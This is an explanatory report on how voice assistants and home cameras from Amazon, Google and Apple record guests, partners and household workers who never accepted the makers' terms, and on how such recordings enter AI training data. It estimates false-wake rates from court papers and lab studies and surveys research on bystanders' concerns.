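# Training AI on household recordings of people who did not agree to it

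## How speech in a home becomes training data

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri take spoken requests through microphones in speakers, displays and other household devices. The companies train the models behind these assistants on some of what the microphones pick up. The person who set up a device accepted terms that describe this use. The microphones also pick up the voices of guests, partners, children and household workers, who usually did not accept any terms.

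Suppose a dinner guest mentions a new Lexus. The speaker on the kitchen counter wrongly matches the word to "Alexa" and starts sending the conversation to Amazon, which stores the clip under the host's account and can later use it to train speech recognition. In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge observed that Amazon's account of how its devices wake implies daily mistakes in a home where someone drives a Lexus or is named Alexa. The plaintiffs live with Alexa devices, some of them registered by another member of the household. According to the order, Amazon has told customers since at least 2019 that it keeps accidental recordings in the same way as others, and that people review a small sample of requests to train its systems. Amazon also produced undisputed evidence that nobody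 had reviewed the accidental recordings tied to the plaintiffs' accounts. The kitchen example therefore follows documented practice, but the ruling does not show that any particular person's words were used to train a model.

The *owner* (the "registrant" in the court papers) is the person who set up the device and accepted the maker's terms. A *bystander* is anyone else whose voice or image the device captures, whether they live in the home, visit it or work there. The *wake word* is the word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", that makes the assistant start sending sound to its maker. A *false wake* is a recording that starts even though nobody addressed the device.

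### The path of a recording

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the European Union's data protection authorities. Its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) break the process into steps that still largely match the makers' own descriptions.

The device's microphone is on even during standby. The device holds a few seconds of sound in a short-term memory called a buffer and checks it for the wake word, without sending any audio elsewhere. A guest's conversation passes through the buffer too, and normally goes no further. Anyone who can reach the device can also turn off its microphone. On Amazon's Echo speakers, for example, the microphone button cuts power to the microphones.

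The comparison produces a confidence score, and the device starts streaming when the score passes a threshold. A high threshold makes the device miss real requests, and a low one makes it react to other words. The EDPB explains that makers that run a second check on their servers tend to set the device's threshold low, so that real requests almost always get through, and leave the stricter test to the server. This is convenient for the owner, but it means a guest's speech has already left the home when the stricter test takes place. The stream also includes a fraction of a second of sound from before the wake word, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

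Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* call the second check "cloud verification". If the server does not find the wake word either, Amazon stops processing the audio and ends the stream. This limits how much of a conversation is sent to Amazon, but some audio can remain, since the same FAQs tell owners that they can find and delete recordings from false wakes in their Alexa history. The plaintiffs in the Washington case put the average at one to three false wakes per device per month.

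If the server confirms the wake word, software transcribes the speech and interprets the request. When the request involves another company's app, the assistant's maker sends the interpreted request to that company. Amazon may send app developers a transcript, which can include a bystander's words, but not the recording. The assistant then replies and returns to standby.

Newer assistants delay that return. Amazon's Follow Up Mode keeps the microphone available so that users can make another request without repeating the wake word. Amazon turns it on for compatible devices when an owner joins Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant. Amazon acknowledges that the mode can make mistakes when someone asks Alexa a question and then starts talking to another person in the room. Google has a similar feature, Continued Conversation. Google says that once the owner enables it, it works for everyone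 in the house, including guests, and that improved software separates commands from household chatter. With these features, an assistant can pick up a bystander's speech even if nothing in it resembles a wake word.

A device can also record a guest during an ordinary request. If the owner asks for a timer while the guest is talking, both voices are in the clip.

Storage, human review and training come after the assistant replies. The EDPB gives the example of a user who has to repeat a command three times because the assistant does not understand it. The maker sends all three recordings, including any background voices, and their transcripts to reviewers, who correct the text. It then adds the recordings and corrected transcripts to the training set. Failed requests are useful for training because the system handled them badly, and it is likely to fail in a kitchen full of people. Amazon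 lists the variety of acoustic environments among its reasons for training on real recordings.

Review also exposes bystanders because people may listen to their recordings. In 2019 Bloomberg, The Guardian and the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that reviewers were rating clips for Amazon, Google and Apple. A clip can identify the speaker even without a name attached. Comparitech's *A complete guide to smart speaker privacy* recounts that leaked Google clips contained addresses and other sensitive details, which VRT NWS could use to contact the people affected.

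A maker can easily exclude a recording only before training a system on it. Afterwards, the owner can still delete the clip, but Amazon reserves the right to keep and use systems already trained on it.

Until the assistant replies, its maker is using the recording to do what somebody asked. The EDPB treats improving a model as a separate purpose, with different consequences in European law, because the assistant already works without further training. A maker can therefore answer a guest's question about the weather and discard the recording. When the assistant activates by mistake, there is no request to answer, and the main reason to keep the recording is improvement. Recordings of mistakes are useful for teaching a detector not to repeat them, and Google uses transcripts of accidental activations for this purpose. Later bystanders benefit from this training, but nobody asked the people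 in the recordings whether they agreed to it.

### Whose speech the device captures

*Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a classification by Saqib and colleagues that sorts smart-home bystanders by their relation to the household. Live-in bystanders are family members and tenants, visiting bystanders are guests and friends, and uninvolved bystanders are neighbours and passers-by. He and colleagues also count domestic workers as visiting bystanders. Close family and friends tend to worry less about their data than visitors who hardly know the device's owner or have no say over the space.

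The EDPB divides assistant users into three groups. A registered user bought the device or set up the account. A non-registered user knowingly speaks to a device that someone else set up. An accidental user activates the device without knowing it, which can happen to the owner too.

A designer needs both schemes because a person's class can change under one while staying the same under the other. The dinner guest is a visiting bystander all evening, but becomes a non-registered user when asking the speaker for a song and an accidental user when mentioning the Lexus. Since one person can produce recordings of different standing within a few minutes, a label attached to the person will not tell a maker how to treat each clip. Someone who talks in the background of the owner's request fits none of the EDPB's classes well, having made no request, knowingly or otherwise. The EDPB deals with this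 person's voice separately, as that of another individual, which the service does not need.

### What Amazon, Google and Apple do with home recordings

Amazon trains its machine-learning models on customers' interactions with Alexa, and people review what it calls "an extremely small sample" of them. A reviewer might notice that the software turned a question about the weather in Austin into one about Boston. Owners can opt out of having their voice recordings used for development with a switch under "Help Improve Alexa", according to TechRadar's *Every Alexa privacy setting and how to change them*.

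Until March 2025, some owners could also keep the recordings at home. Three models, the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15, could process speech on the device, but Amazon planned to end the option on March 28 (Washington Times, 2025). Only US users with English settings could use it, and UNB reported that, by Amazon's count, fewer than 0.03% of customers did. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes the company's reason, that new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis, agreed in an interview with WashU that speakers lack the power to run large models. But he argued that other designs would give users more control, and pointed to Apple's more selective use of the cloud.

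Amazon moved the affected owners to a setting named "Don't save recordings". Under this setting, Amazon deletes the audio after processing the request, but the audio has already left the home, and Amazon keeps the transcript for 30 days, partly to improve its services. The setting also disables voice ID, which Alexa uses to tell household members apart, so an owner who chooses the most protective storage option loses one way to separate their own speech from a guest's. Even requests that an Echo handles offline go to Amazon once the connection returns.

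Google is gradually moving its speakers and displays from the older Google Assistant to Gemini for Home. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* says the new assistant is immediately available to everyone in the home after the switch. While the Home History setting is on, Google uses activity such as voice queries to develop its services, including training generative AI models, according to its *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*. Google gives the audio and video recordings themselves to human reviewers, or uses them to improve models, only with separate consent. On speakers that still run Google Assistant, the Web & App Activity setting also lets Google use what people ask to improve its services.

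For guests whom the device cannot identify, Google goes further and promises not to train its AI models on either their audio or their transcripts. It stores the transcripts temporarily to deal with technical problems. This is the clearest protection for bystanders in any of the three companies' terms, but it has gaps:

- It depends on the device recognising that the speaker is a guest. Google warns that voice recognition can mistake one person for another, and a guest whose voice passes for the owner's would presumably come under the owner's settings.
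- Google also uses transcripts of accidental activations to reduce such activations, and does not explain which rule applies when the accidental speaker is a guest.
- Google's help page on guests warns that activity in an unrecognised voice may end up in the owner's account, where the owner can see it. Its privacy page, by contrast, describes Home History as unavailable to guests.

A guest can say "Hey Google, turn on Guest Mode", and Google then automatically deletes recordings and assistant activity from the owner's account. Bystanders have few other controls, and this one helps only those who know the phrase. The owner's acknowledgment of the Gemini for Home disclosures covers all current and future users in the home, and Google asks the owner to discuss those disclosures with the household, including children and guests.

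Apple stores transcripts of Siri requests by default but stores the audio only if the owner opts in, according to its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* (February 2026). It may use the transcripts to fine-tune Siri, search and speech recognition models. If Siri wakes by mistake and produces a transcript, Apple could keep a bystander's words even when it doesn't keep the audio. If the owner opts in, Apple may also store audio, which only its own employees may listen to, according to *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* (October 2026). The choice an owner makes on an iPhone carries over to connected devices they later set up with that phone, so a choice made with a personal phone in mind can determine whether Apple may store speech recorded by a shared speaker.

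| Maker | Setting that governs training | If the owner changes nothing | How long the maker keeps the material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Use of Voice Recordings | Amazon may train on recordings | Until the owner deletes it, or 3 or 18 months if the owner chooses |
| Google | Home History | Google trains on the activity of adults it recognises | 18 months, adjustable to 3, 36 or no limit; up to 24 hours with the setting off |
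| Apple | Improve Siri and Dictation | Apple may train on transcripts, not audio | Up to two years; longer for samples that people reviewed |

The owner controls all these settings. The pattern extends beyond American companies. He and colleagues examined 49 Chinese smart-home apps, 36 of which could operate cameras, and found no privacy controls for bystanders in any category of device.

### Devices without a wake word

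A wake word keeps most conversation from reaching the maker, despite its errors, but a home camera has no similar filter once the owner turns on recording. Google then processes video and sound from its Nest Cam and stores them for a period that depends on the subscription, such as 30 or 60 days. The footage includes anyone who walks past or talks nearby. Google commits to showing a light or similar signal whenever a camera sends it video. If the owner turns on face recognition, the software also processes strangers' faces so that it can report them as unfamiliar, and Google tells owners that they may need visitors' consent. Google gets consent to use Gemini for Home footage for model improvement from the account holder, who may not be the person recorded.

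Other devices react to sounds. With a subscription to Alexa Emergency Assist, an Echo can start sending audio when it detects a smoke alarm, and Amazon stores the recording, including any speech it captured. Google's Nest Hub, by contrast, can log coughing and snoring at night while keeping the audio on the device. It may still mistake a partner's cough for the owner's, and Google asks owners to get permission from people nearby before turning the feature on.

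Wearables and robots carry their sensors around with them. *Covert Surveillance in Smart Devices* (Shouli, Bobkova and Shrestha, 2025), a review of 171 publications, notes that recording technology has spread to toys, headphones and cars, and that wearables also put people near the user at risk. Amazon says its home robot Astro can detect people and recognise faces. This means that a camera moves through the home and software analyses the people in view, but it doesn't show that Amazon trains on the footage. Whether recordings from a robot or wearable are used for training depends on the product's terms.

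## Estimating how much of other people's speech is captured

Amazon, Google and Apple do not appear to publish figures on how many bystanders their devices record. An estimate has to start from something narrower, the number of false wakes. The most useful figures on those come from the Washington lawsuit over Alexa recordings, Garner v. Amazon. Besides the plaintiffs' average of one to three false wakes per device per month, the March 2026 order of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington gives three figures:

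- An Alexa device decides about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard its wake word.
- About one in a million of these decisions is a false wake.
- About one recording in a hundred comes from a false wake.

The rate per decision appears in a footnote about Amazon's public messaging. Amazon called false wakes "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to call them "very rare" in public, because most people will eventually experience one. The judge ruled before trial and had to read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour, so these figures are not findings of fact.

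### One device over a month

At a rate of one false wake per million decisions, 2.4 million decisions a month would produce 2.4 false wakes, which is within the plaintiffs' range of one to three. Both figures may come from the same Amazon data, so the match is weak confirmation. If false wakes are 1% of the device's recordings, it makes about 240 recordings a month, or 8 a day. The plaintiffs' full range would give 100 to 300 a month.

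Eight exchanges per device per day is plausible. *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports 2,552 exchanges with 15 Alexa speakers placed in older people's homes for four weeks each, or about six per device per day.

The "one in a million" and "one in a hundred" error rates describe the same mistakes, the first as a share of the device's decisions and the second as a share of its recordings. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the device makes nearly one decision a second. Almost all of these decisions concern silence, television or talk that sounds nothing like the wake word, and only about one in 10,000 leads to a recording. People address the device so rarely that a detector can ignore ordinary sound almost perfectly and still make 1% of its recordings by mistake.

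Anyone assembling training data needs the one-in-a-hundred figure, because a training set is made of recordings. But the figure depends on how often a household uses its device. If a household makes one request a day and its device still has 2.4 false wakes a month, about 7% of its recordings are mistakes. The judge also noted that the rate probably varies widely from home to home.

### A fleet of devices

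Gülen (2026, *Amazon: 97% of our devices are ready for Alexa+*) reports that Amazon has sold more than 600 million devices. At 2.4 false wakes each a month, 600 million devices would produce 1.44 billion a month. Yet the plaintiffs' evidence in the court order suggests "hundreds of millions" of false wakes in total since Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014. At the same rate, even the 100 million devices that Amazon had reported selling by 2019 would produce 240 million a month, or almost 2.9 billion a year.

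The calculation can also start from the total and estimate the number of devices. "Hundreds of millions" means less than a billion. At 2.4 false wakes per device per month, a billion would take about 417 million months of device use, or an average of about 3 million devices over eleven years. That is a small fraction of the number Amazon sold.

Sold devices that are not in use can hardly explain a gap this large. The total may cover only some countries, models or years. It may include only the false wakes that Amazon recognised as such, or only the recordings it still held. The monthly average may describe heavily used devices rather than the whole fleet. The order does not settle any of this. Biometric Update's *Alexa, sue Amazon* reports that the plaintiffs alleged Alexa had recorded bits of "billions" of conversations, which is closer to the result of the multiplication. Designers should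 therefore estimate scale from the monthly rate, stating the number of active devices as an assumption, rather than quote the total.

### Laboratory tests from 2019 and 2020

Two research groups have independently tested false wakes at length. Both used speakers that predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, so their numbers are out of date.

Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, just over a million words, to seven smart speakers. They ran the full test twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the speakers' lights to see when each one was active, and used subtitles to check whether anyone had said the wake word. They found no sign of constant recording. The most error-prone speaker in the American tests, which ran Microsoft's Cortana, had 54 distinct false wakes, or 0.40 per hour of television.

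The paper's better-known figure of 0.95 false wakes an hour comes from one Echo Dot, set to the wake word "Echo", during one show, *Riverdale*. Even 0.40 is somewhat high, because the researchers pooled the two rounds and most false wakes did not recur every time. A single playing would have produced between 0.2 and 0.4 an hour.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum (*Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, 2020) placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber. They played 13 samples of 24 hours twice each and replayed every suspected trigger ten times. They counted triggers more strictly than the Northeastern group, discarding those caused by related words such as "Alexander". Twelve of the samples were television, news and read speech. The thirteenth was recorded at real dinner parties in people's homes, each with two hosts and two guests,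 and comes closest in either study to a bystander's situation.

| Wake word | False wakes in 12 days of television, news and read speech | False wakes in one day of dinner parties |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 99 | 1 |
| Computer | 77 | 3 |
| Echo | 43 | 0 |
| Amazon | 57 | 10 |
| OK/Hey Google | 16 | 7 |
| Hey Siri | 8 | 1 |
| Cortana | 197 | 1 |

The dinner-party counts are too small to give reliable rates, but they suggest that television may be a poor stand-in for guests. False wakes for "Alexa" fell from about eight a day to one. The researchers attribute the generally lower dinner counts to fewer spoken words. But Google's speaker woke falsely more often at dinners, seven times in one day compared with 16 times in twelve days of everything else.

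These rates look far worse than Amazon's. In the television, news and read speech, "Alexa" woke by mistake about once every three hours, while Amazon's 2.4 a month is once every 300 hours. Much of the difference is presumably because a speaker in a home hears nobody for most of the month. If it hears two hours of conversation a day, 2.4 false wakes a month is one per 25 hours of talk. The Bochum group got one in 24 hours of dinner parties, which is compatible with the court figure, though a single event cannot confirm a rate.

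The number of false wakes also depends on whether one counts them at the speaker or at the maker's server, which checks each trigger a second time. Schönherr and colleagues found that the server wrongly accepted about half of the triggers. A maker that counts only those would therefore report about half as many false wakes as someone watching the light on the speaker. On the Echo they examined, even a rejected trigger sent at least one or two seconds of sound to Amazon, and an accepted one could easily send ten seconds or more. The same Echo accepted a weaker match when it was playing music, lowering its threshold from 0.57 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a party with music may produce more false wakes than a quiet dinner.

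Most false wakes were short. Dubois and colleagues measured medians of up to four seconds, although a tenth of those on Apple's HomePod lasted at least ten seconds. At four seconds each, 2.4 false wakes a month would capture about ten seconds of speech in one household. Across 100 million active devices, that would be roughly 270,000 hours of potential training data a month.

The Northeastern and Imperial group saw more false wakes with Spanish dialogue and unclear speech, and suggested that people who speak English less clearly or sit farther from the smart speaker may face a higher risk. That could include many guests and household workers. But the researchers could not isolate the cause because most false wakes were not repeatable.

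### Evidence on current assistants

No independent count of false wakes on Alexa+ or Gemini for Home seems to exist yet. In recent engineering research, *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) compares wake-word detectors at 0.1 false alarms an hour, and *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) sets its threshold to allow up to 0.5. Those limits are 30 and 150 times Amazon's average per hour of elapsed time, but they are experimental settings, not measurements of a product, and the 2026 test joins utterances together without any silence between them. A designer can still adopt false wakes per hour of speech as a unit because, unlike a monthly average, it can be carried over from a quiet home to a busy one.

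The closest thing to a recent measurement comes from Samsung. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) used 3,667 interactions with a commercial voice assistant, of which people had labelled 1,309 (36%) as unintentional. That share is not a false-wake rate, because the collection evidently does not represent everyday use. Only 100 of the 2,358 genuine commands had no problem such as noise or a cut-off word.

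The Samsung results show that false wakes are hard to count automatically. The researchers' improved system, set to act only when it was at least 90% confident, caught 41% of the unintentional activations. It also wrongly blocked 6.5% of the genuine commands that had some problem with the sound or context. A maker that used software like this to count its false wakes would miss more than half of them. Amazon has not made public how it arrived at its figure of one in a hundred, so that figure could have the same weakness.

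### Speech that false-wake counts leave out

False-wake figures exclude people talking in the background of a genuine request, because the device was activated correctly. In the worked example, about 238 of the 240 recordings are genuine requests. If just over 1% of those contain a bystander's voice, background speech accounts for more recordings than false wakes do.

The real share of commands that capture background speech is probably well above 1%. In Samsung's collection, 525 of the genuine commands, or 22%, had one person talking in the background, and 159 had a small group. The collection over-represents difficult audio, and some of the background voices may come from a television or the owner's family. But even at 5%, a device would record background speech 12 times a month, five times as often as it wakes by mistake. Saraswat and colleagues state that users had consented to product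 improvement under the terms of service, but they do not mention the people in the background.

Transcripts are little help in finding bystanders' voices. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on sentences recorded by a distant microphone, some with a babble of other voices. None of the systems transcribed the background talk. Instead, they mostly dropped words from the main speaker. A single clear voice near the device might be transcribed better than babble, but a maker that searches its transcripts for bystanders will still find too few, so it has to examine the audio.

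The count also misses speech captured during follow-up listening, because Amazon's Follow Up Mode and Google's Continued Conversation don't require the wake word again. If the microphone stays available for five seconds after each of 240 requests in a month, that adds 20 minutes in which the device can mistake ordinary conversation for a command. Neither company appears to publish how often this happens.

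For devices that record continuously, the estimate should start from the hours of recording and the number of people present, not the false-wake rate. A home camera that records sound for one hour a day while visitors are in the room collects 30 hours in a month, whereas 2.4 false wakes, at a generous ten seconds each, come to 24 seconds. A fault can make an ordinary smart speaker record continuously too. Dubois and colleagues mention a bug that made Google's Home Mini send audio continuously, which an average from normal operation would not predict.

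### From devices to people

All of these rates describe devices, so they don't measure how much of a particular bystander's speech is captured. The plaintiffs in Garner had this problem. According to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), people who had not registered a device could not sue for damages as a group under state wiretap laws, because they had no method to count how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each of them.

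For a visit, a rough estimate has two parts:

*expected recordings = (hours of talk × false wakes per hour of talk) + (requests made × share of requests that catch the guest's voice)*

If a guest stays for a three-hour dinner and the host makes two requests to the device, the guest can expect about 0.56 recordings. False wakes account for 0.12 of these, at one per 25 hours of talk. The host's requests account for the other 0.44, using Samsung's 22% as a placeholder for the share of requests that also record the guest. Nearly four-fifths of the expected recordings therefore come from the device working as intended. If the guest also asks the device for a song, that adds one more recording. The same formula gives a much higher figure for a live-in partner or a nanny, who spends far more hours within range.

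The weakest number in this calculation is the share of requests in which the device also records someone else's voice. A maker could measure it by having people listen to a sample of customers' recordings, but that would subject bystanders to a review they never agreed to. It could instead measure the share in test homes where everyone present, including guests, has agreed to take part.

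## What partners, guests and household workers know and object to

*Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 papers published up to August 2024, most of them based on interviews, surveys or design workshops. In almost all of the studies the review examined for this concern, bystanders worried about what smart-home devices collect, whether or not they felt entitled to privacy in someone else's home.

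Most of this research is about being watched or overheard, often by the device's owner. Researchers have rarely asked bystanders whether a company may train a model on their voices, so much of the evidence below is indirect.

### Owners

*Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. The researchers' browser extension fetched each owner's stored recordings, picked five at random and let the owner listen to each one before answering questions about it. The recruitment notice did not mention privacy, but having to install the extension may have put off the most cautious people.

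At the time, Amazon and Google kept recordings indefinitely unless the owner deleted them. Only 48% of the owners knew this, while 41% thought the companies kept the audio temporarily and 4% thought they didn't keep it. Owners who don't know that a recording exists can't warn their guests about it. Both companies have since added retention settings, so these percentages may no longer hold.

The clips also give a rough idea of whose voices the companies store. Owners identified themselves as the main speaker in 53.5% of recordings, another member of the household in 32.4% and a guest in 4.3%. In more than a third of the clips, the main voice belonged to someone who may never have accepted the maker's terms. Most of these people were talking to the device, unlike the people in the background speech discussed earlier.

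Owners judged over 10% of the recordings to be unintentional, about ten times the share in the Garner court papers. The researchers had already removed clips that the assistant had marked as invalid, so the full share was probably higher. However, the smart speakers were older models, and owners may have misjudged some clips.

Malkin and colleagues also concluded that owners are more protective of other people's recordings than of their own, but the numbers behind this are small. Of the 52 owners who wanted to delete at least one clip, about seven mentioned a child's voice as a reason and four a guest's. Guests were the main speakers in 4.3% of all clips and the stated reason for 4.2% of deletions, which suggests that owners were no keener to delete a guest's voice than any other. The difference was a little larger for children, who accounted for 8.5% of deletions and at least 6.75% of clips.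 Some owners may have deleted a guest's clip and given another reason, so these comparisons could understate their concern. Still, the researchers treat the idea as a hypothesis for later work, and a maker shouldn't count on owners to protect their guests' interests.

In *Alexa, Are You Listening?* (2018), Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub asked 17 smart speaker users to keep a diary for a week and then interviewed them at home. They also interviewed 17 people who had considered buying a speaker and decided against it, mostly for reasons other than price. Eight of these non-users had decided against it because of privacy. The users expressed few concerns, and the six who reported accidental activations found them funny.

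Even if these non-users refused to buy a speaker, they can still be recorded when they visit a friend who owns one, and a survey of owners leaves them out. The study recruited 34 participants around one American university town, so it can't show how common such guests are.

Owners can also listen to recordings of bystanders. One user in Lau and colleagues' study listened to what house sitters had asked the speaker, for entertainment. Another wanted to keep recordings of their young children's voices forever, like baby pictures. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, only four owners had ever discussed a recording with the person they heard in it, and three of those cases involved children.

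### Partners, flatmates and guests

For *Owning and Sharing* (2021), Meng, Keküllüoğlu and Vaniea interviewed ten people who lived with a smart speaker and nine who had encountered one as visitors. Most were students or young professionals in Edinburgh, and their average age was about 26. They were also asked to draw what happens when a speaker carries out a request, and most drew a light bulb responding with no outside company involved.

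Six of the ten residents lived with a device registered to a father, flatmate or partner. Five of those six called themselves owners and used the device as an owner would, but they had no access to the account and could not change the settings that govern training. Many of them would therefore give the wrong answer to a consent screen that asks "Are you the owner?"

Two of the residents said a speaker arrived without any discussion. One found out over dinner, when a flatmate's music started playing from it in the kitchen. This resident told the flatmate she should have asked first, but later grew fond of the speaker and now uses it. The other came home to a speaker a partner had bought, and remained uncomfortable with what they called "a potential spy in the house". This resident, a lawyer, pointed out that other people might take leaving the speaker in place as agreement, although the lawyer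 had never accepted its terms.

No participant recalled telling a visitor about a speaker or hearing about one from a host, apart from two visitors who had come partly to see the new device. One resident's speaker stood where guests would not notice it. Most visitors who discovered a speaker were curious or excited, and three were annoyed. Meng and colleagues found that visitors and residents had much the same concerns, mainly about constant listening and unclear uses of data. The 19 participants, who were young and mostly well educated, are enough to show that such concerns exist but too few to rule out a difference between the two groups.

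Politeness also discouraged people from using someone else's speaker. One participant, who had a speaker at home, compared using a host's speaker without permission to taking food from the host's cupboards. One visitor never spoke to the device because it belonged to a friend's parents. Guests who hesitate to ask a speaker for the news are unlikely to ask the host to unplug it.

### Owners and bystanders compared

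It is hard to tell from interviews whether bystanders' views come from being bystanders or from the kind of people who become bystanders. *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the perspectives of both owners and bystanders, because earlier research had mainly asked bystanders about their own concerns. *Who Cares?* (Frik, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports that other work has found that owners and bystanders have different expectations.

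To test the effect of role, Frik and colleagues then randomly assigned 761 people in the United States to imagine being either a device's owner or a bystander. The setting was domestic work, a shared flat, a night at a friend's house or an Airbnb stay, and the device was a speaker, a camera or a door lock. The researchers also varied the type of data, the recipient and the purpose, and participants rated how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data.

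Ratings did not differ significantly between the two roles. Who received the data and for what purpose mattered most. People found it more acceptable to share logs of a bystander's interactions than audio or video, and in some analyses they found sharing data from speakers less acceptable than sharing it from cameras. Whether the owner was open about the device made no significant difference either. People may want to know that a speaker is in the room, but a sign telling them so may not make them any happier about where its data goes.

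The lack of a difference between roles doesn't prove that owners can speak for bystanders. Participants imagined a situation and had nothing at stake. In real homes, owners chose the device, and random assignment also removed this difference, one of the main ones between the groups. Lau and colleagues' refusers would be as likely to play the owner as the bystander. The result does suggest that owners could understand a guest's objection if asked to consider it. Frik and colleagues cite a related study by Musale and Lee, in which people playing the owner gave similar answers about their own data and other occupants' data.

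### Household workers

A nanny or carer may spend more time near a device than its owner does, and depends on that owner for a living. Julia Bernd, a researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in California, and colleagues have studied nannies. Saqib and colleagues report that the nannies' concerns included constant surveillance and employers using cameras to micromanage their work. They also raise the problem that an employer may assume a nanny consented by signing the contract, or by continuing to work after learning about a camera. Frik and colleagues add that nannies generally understood why parents wanted cameras, but wanted at least to know about them.

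According to *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022), Bernd and colleagues surveyed 386 people who encountered smart devices without being their main users, and recommended better communication between them and the main users. Communication helps a guest who feels awkward, but the harder problem for a worker is what the employer might do after the conversation.

For *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao reanalysed 30 interviews from 2022 in Jordan and held 28 more in 2025, after the country had passed a data protection law in 2023. The participants included eight domestic workers in the first round and seven in the second, along with employers, regulators, activists and labour lawyers.

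Most domestic workers in Jordan are migrant women. The country's wage scale sets domestic workers' pay at 125 dinars, less than half of the 260 set for Jordanian nationals. Employers must also provide domestic workers with food and housing. Under the *kafala* (sponsorship) system, a migrant worker cannot resign, change employers or leave the country without the employer's written approval. Employers often keep workers' passports.

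Each of these conditions makes it harder for a worker to object to a recording device. Asking an employer to switch off a speaker can put the worker's job at risk, while the employer risks only some inconvenience. Workers with low pay have little saved for a period without work, and those housed by their employer would lose their home along with the job. Because residence depends on the sponsor, a worker who leaves without permission may also face detention or deportation.

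In 2022, some household workers questioned or tried to negotiate the monitoring in the homes where they worked. By 2025 they had mostly adapted to it, changing how they worked and rested in front of the devices. "Nobody asked me... the camera was just there," one maid said. An activist said that "what appears as acceptance is often survival" and warned against treating the workers' adaptation as consent.

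In 2022, employers mainly defended cameras on safety grounds, but in 2025 some said that the new law did not forbid them. Albayaydh and colleagues call this the "compliance paradox": a law meant to protect privacy gave employers a new way to justify surveillance, because it did not clearly cover private homes and nobody enforced it there.

The study is limited as evidence about training because it is mainly about employers watching workers through cameras, and only two of the seven workers in 2025 were in homes with a smart speaker. Participants also had to know something about smart devices and privacy, which probably excluded workers who did not know that anything was recording them. Sponsorship is not the only pressure on workers to keep quiet, since a person who does not face deportation may still stay silent to keep an employer. The worker who told the interviewer "I cannot say anything"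 was a Jordanian nurse with a part-time job.

### Partners under coercive control

In a home with an abusive partner, the danger may come from the person who controls the account. Saqib and colleagues found four papers on bystanders in hostile households. They report that abusive partners can use smart-home devices to spy on and harass people, and that hiding a device makes the abuse worse. People in these households had more serious concerns about a wider range of devices than people in homes where everyone cooperates.

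A speaker's history is an ordinary feature that can become dangerous. If a woman asks the kitchen speaker for the address of a shelter, the partner who registered the speaker may be able to read or hear the request later. Many people don't know this is possible. In Malkin and colleagues' survey, 72% of owners thought nobody else in the household could access their recordings, and up to 28% of all participants may have been wrong about this. A quarter said they would be uncomfortable if others reviewed their interactions. Everyone surveyed controlled a device, so the researchers expect more concern among people who don't.

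Coercive control also complicates the obvious remedies. If the owner is abusive, control over training settings lets them decide whether recordings of the victim are used. A notification asking the partner to agree would not help much if the owner is standing beside them. Deleting recordings quickly protects victims from being monitored, but Saqib and colleagues point out that it can also destroy evidence the victims need in court. A maker can at least exclude a recording from its training data without erasing the copy that someone might need as evidence.

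### What recurs across countries

Research on bystanders comes mostly from rich countries. Of the 39 studies in Saqib and colleagues' review that reported where their participants lived, 29 took place entirely in the Global North, including 17 in the United States. Four were in Jordan, three in China and one in Malawi, and two covered both richer and poorer countries.

Even so, the Edinburgh flatmate, the partner with the unwanted speaker and the maid in Jordan had the same complaint in very different homes: each found a device already installed. Saqib and colleagues list 14 papers on owners not disclosing devices and 28 on bystanders knowing little about what devices collect. Makers do little to inform bystanders. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) found that English-language policies from major brands mention bystanders mainly in disclaimers that make owners responsible.

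He and colleagues found that the Chinese apps they studied had no controls for bystanders and did not recognise them as people with rights over their own data. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that Chinese users may accept more data collection because they value shared benefits or trust the authorities. But they examined policies and screens without interviewing anyone, so their study can't confirm that Chinese guests or domestic workers feel this way.

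The consequences of objecting vary much more than the complaints do. A flatmate in Edinburgh who objects could start an argument, while a live-in maid in Amman could lose her home. A maker that sells the same product in both countries can't assume that a lack of complaints means the same thing in each.

### Objections to recording and objections to training

Saqib and colleagues sort bystanders' concerns into ten categories, none of which is specifically about training AI. The closest category, how manufacturers handle data, covers eight papers, compared with 19 on spying and intrusive monitoring by people such as owners, employers and landlords. In summarising those eight papers, the reviewers mainly describe fears that companies will predict people's behaviour for advertising or sell their data.

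Malkin and colleagues came closer, asking owners how they would feel if the company used each recording for various purposes:

- Owners accepted using 74% of the recordings to improve the assistant, and 66% to give them new functions from the same company.
- They rejected using 49% of the recordings for the company's own promotions, and 65% for promotions from other companies.
- They rejected quality control by a computer program for 15% of the recordings, and quality control by a person for 31%.

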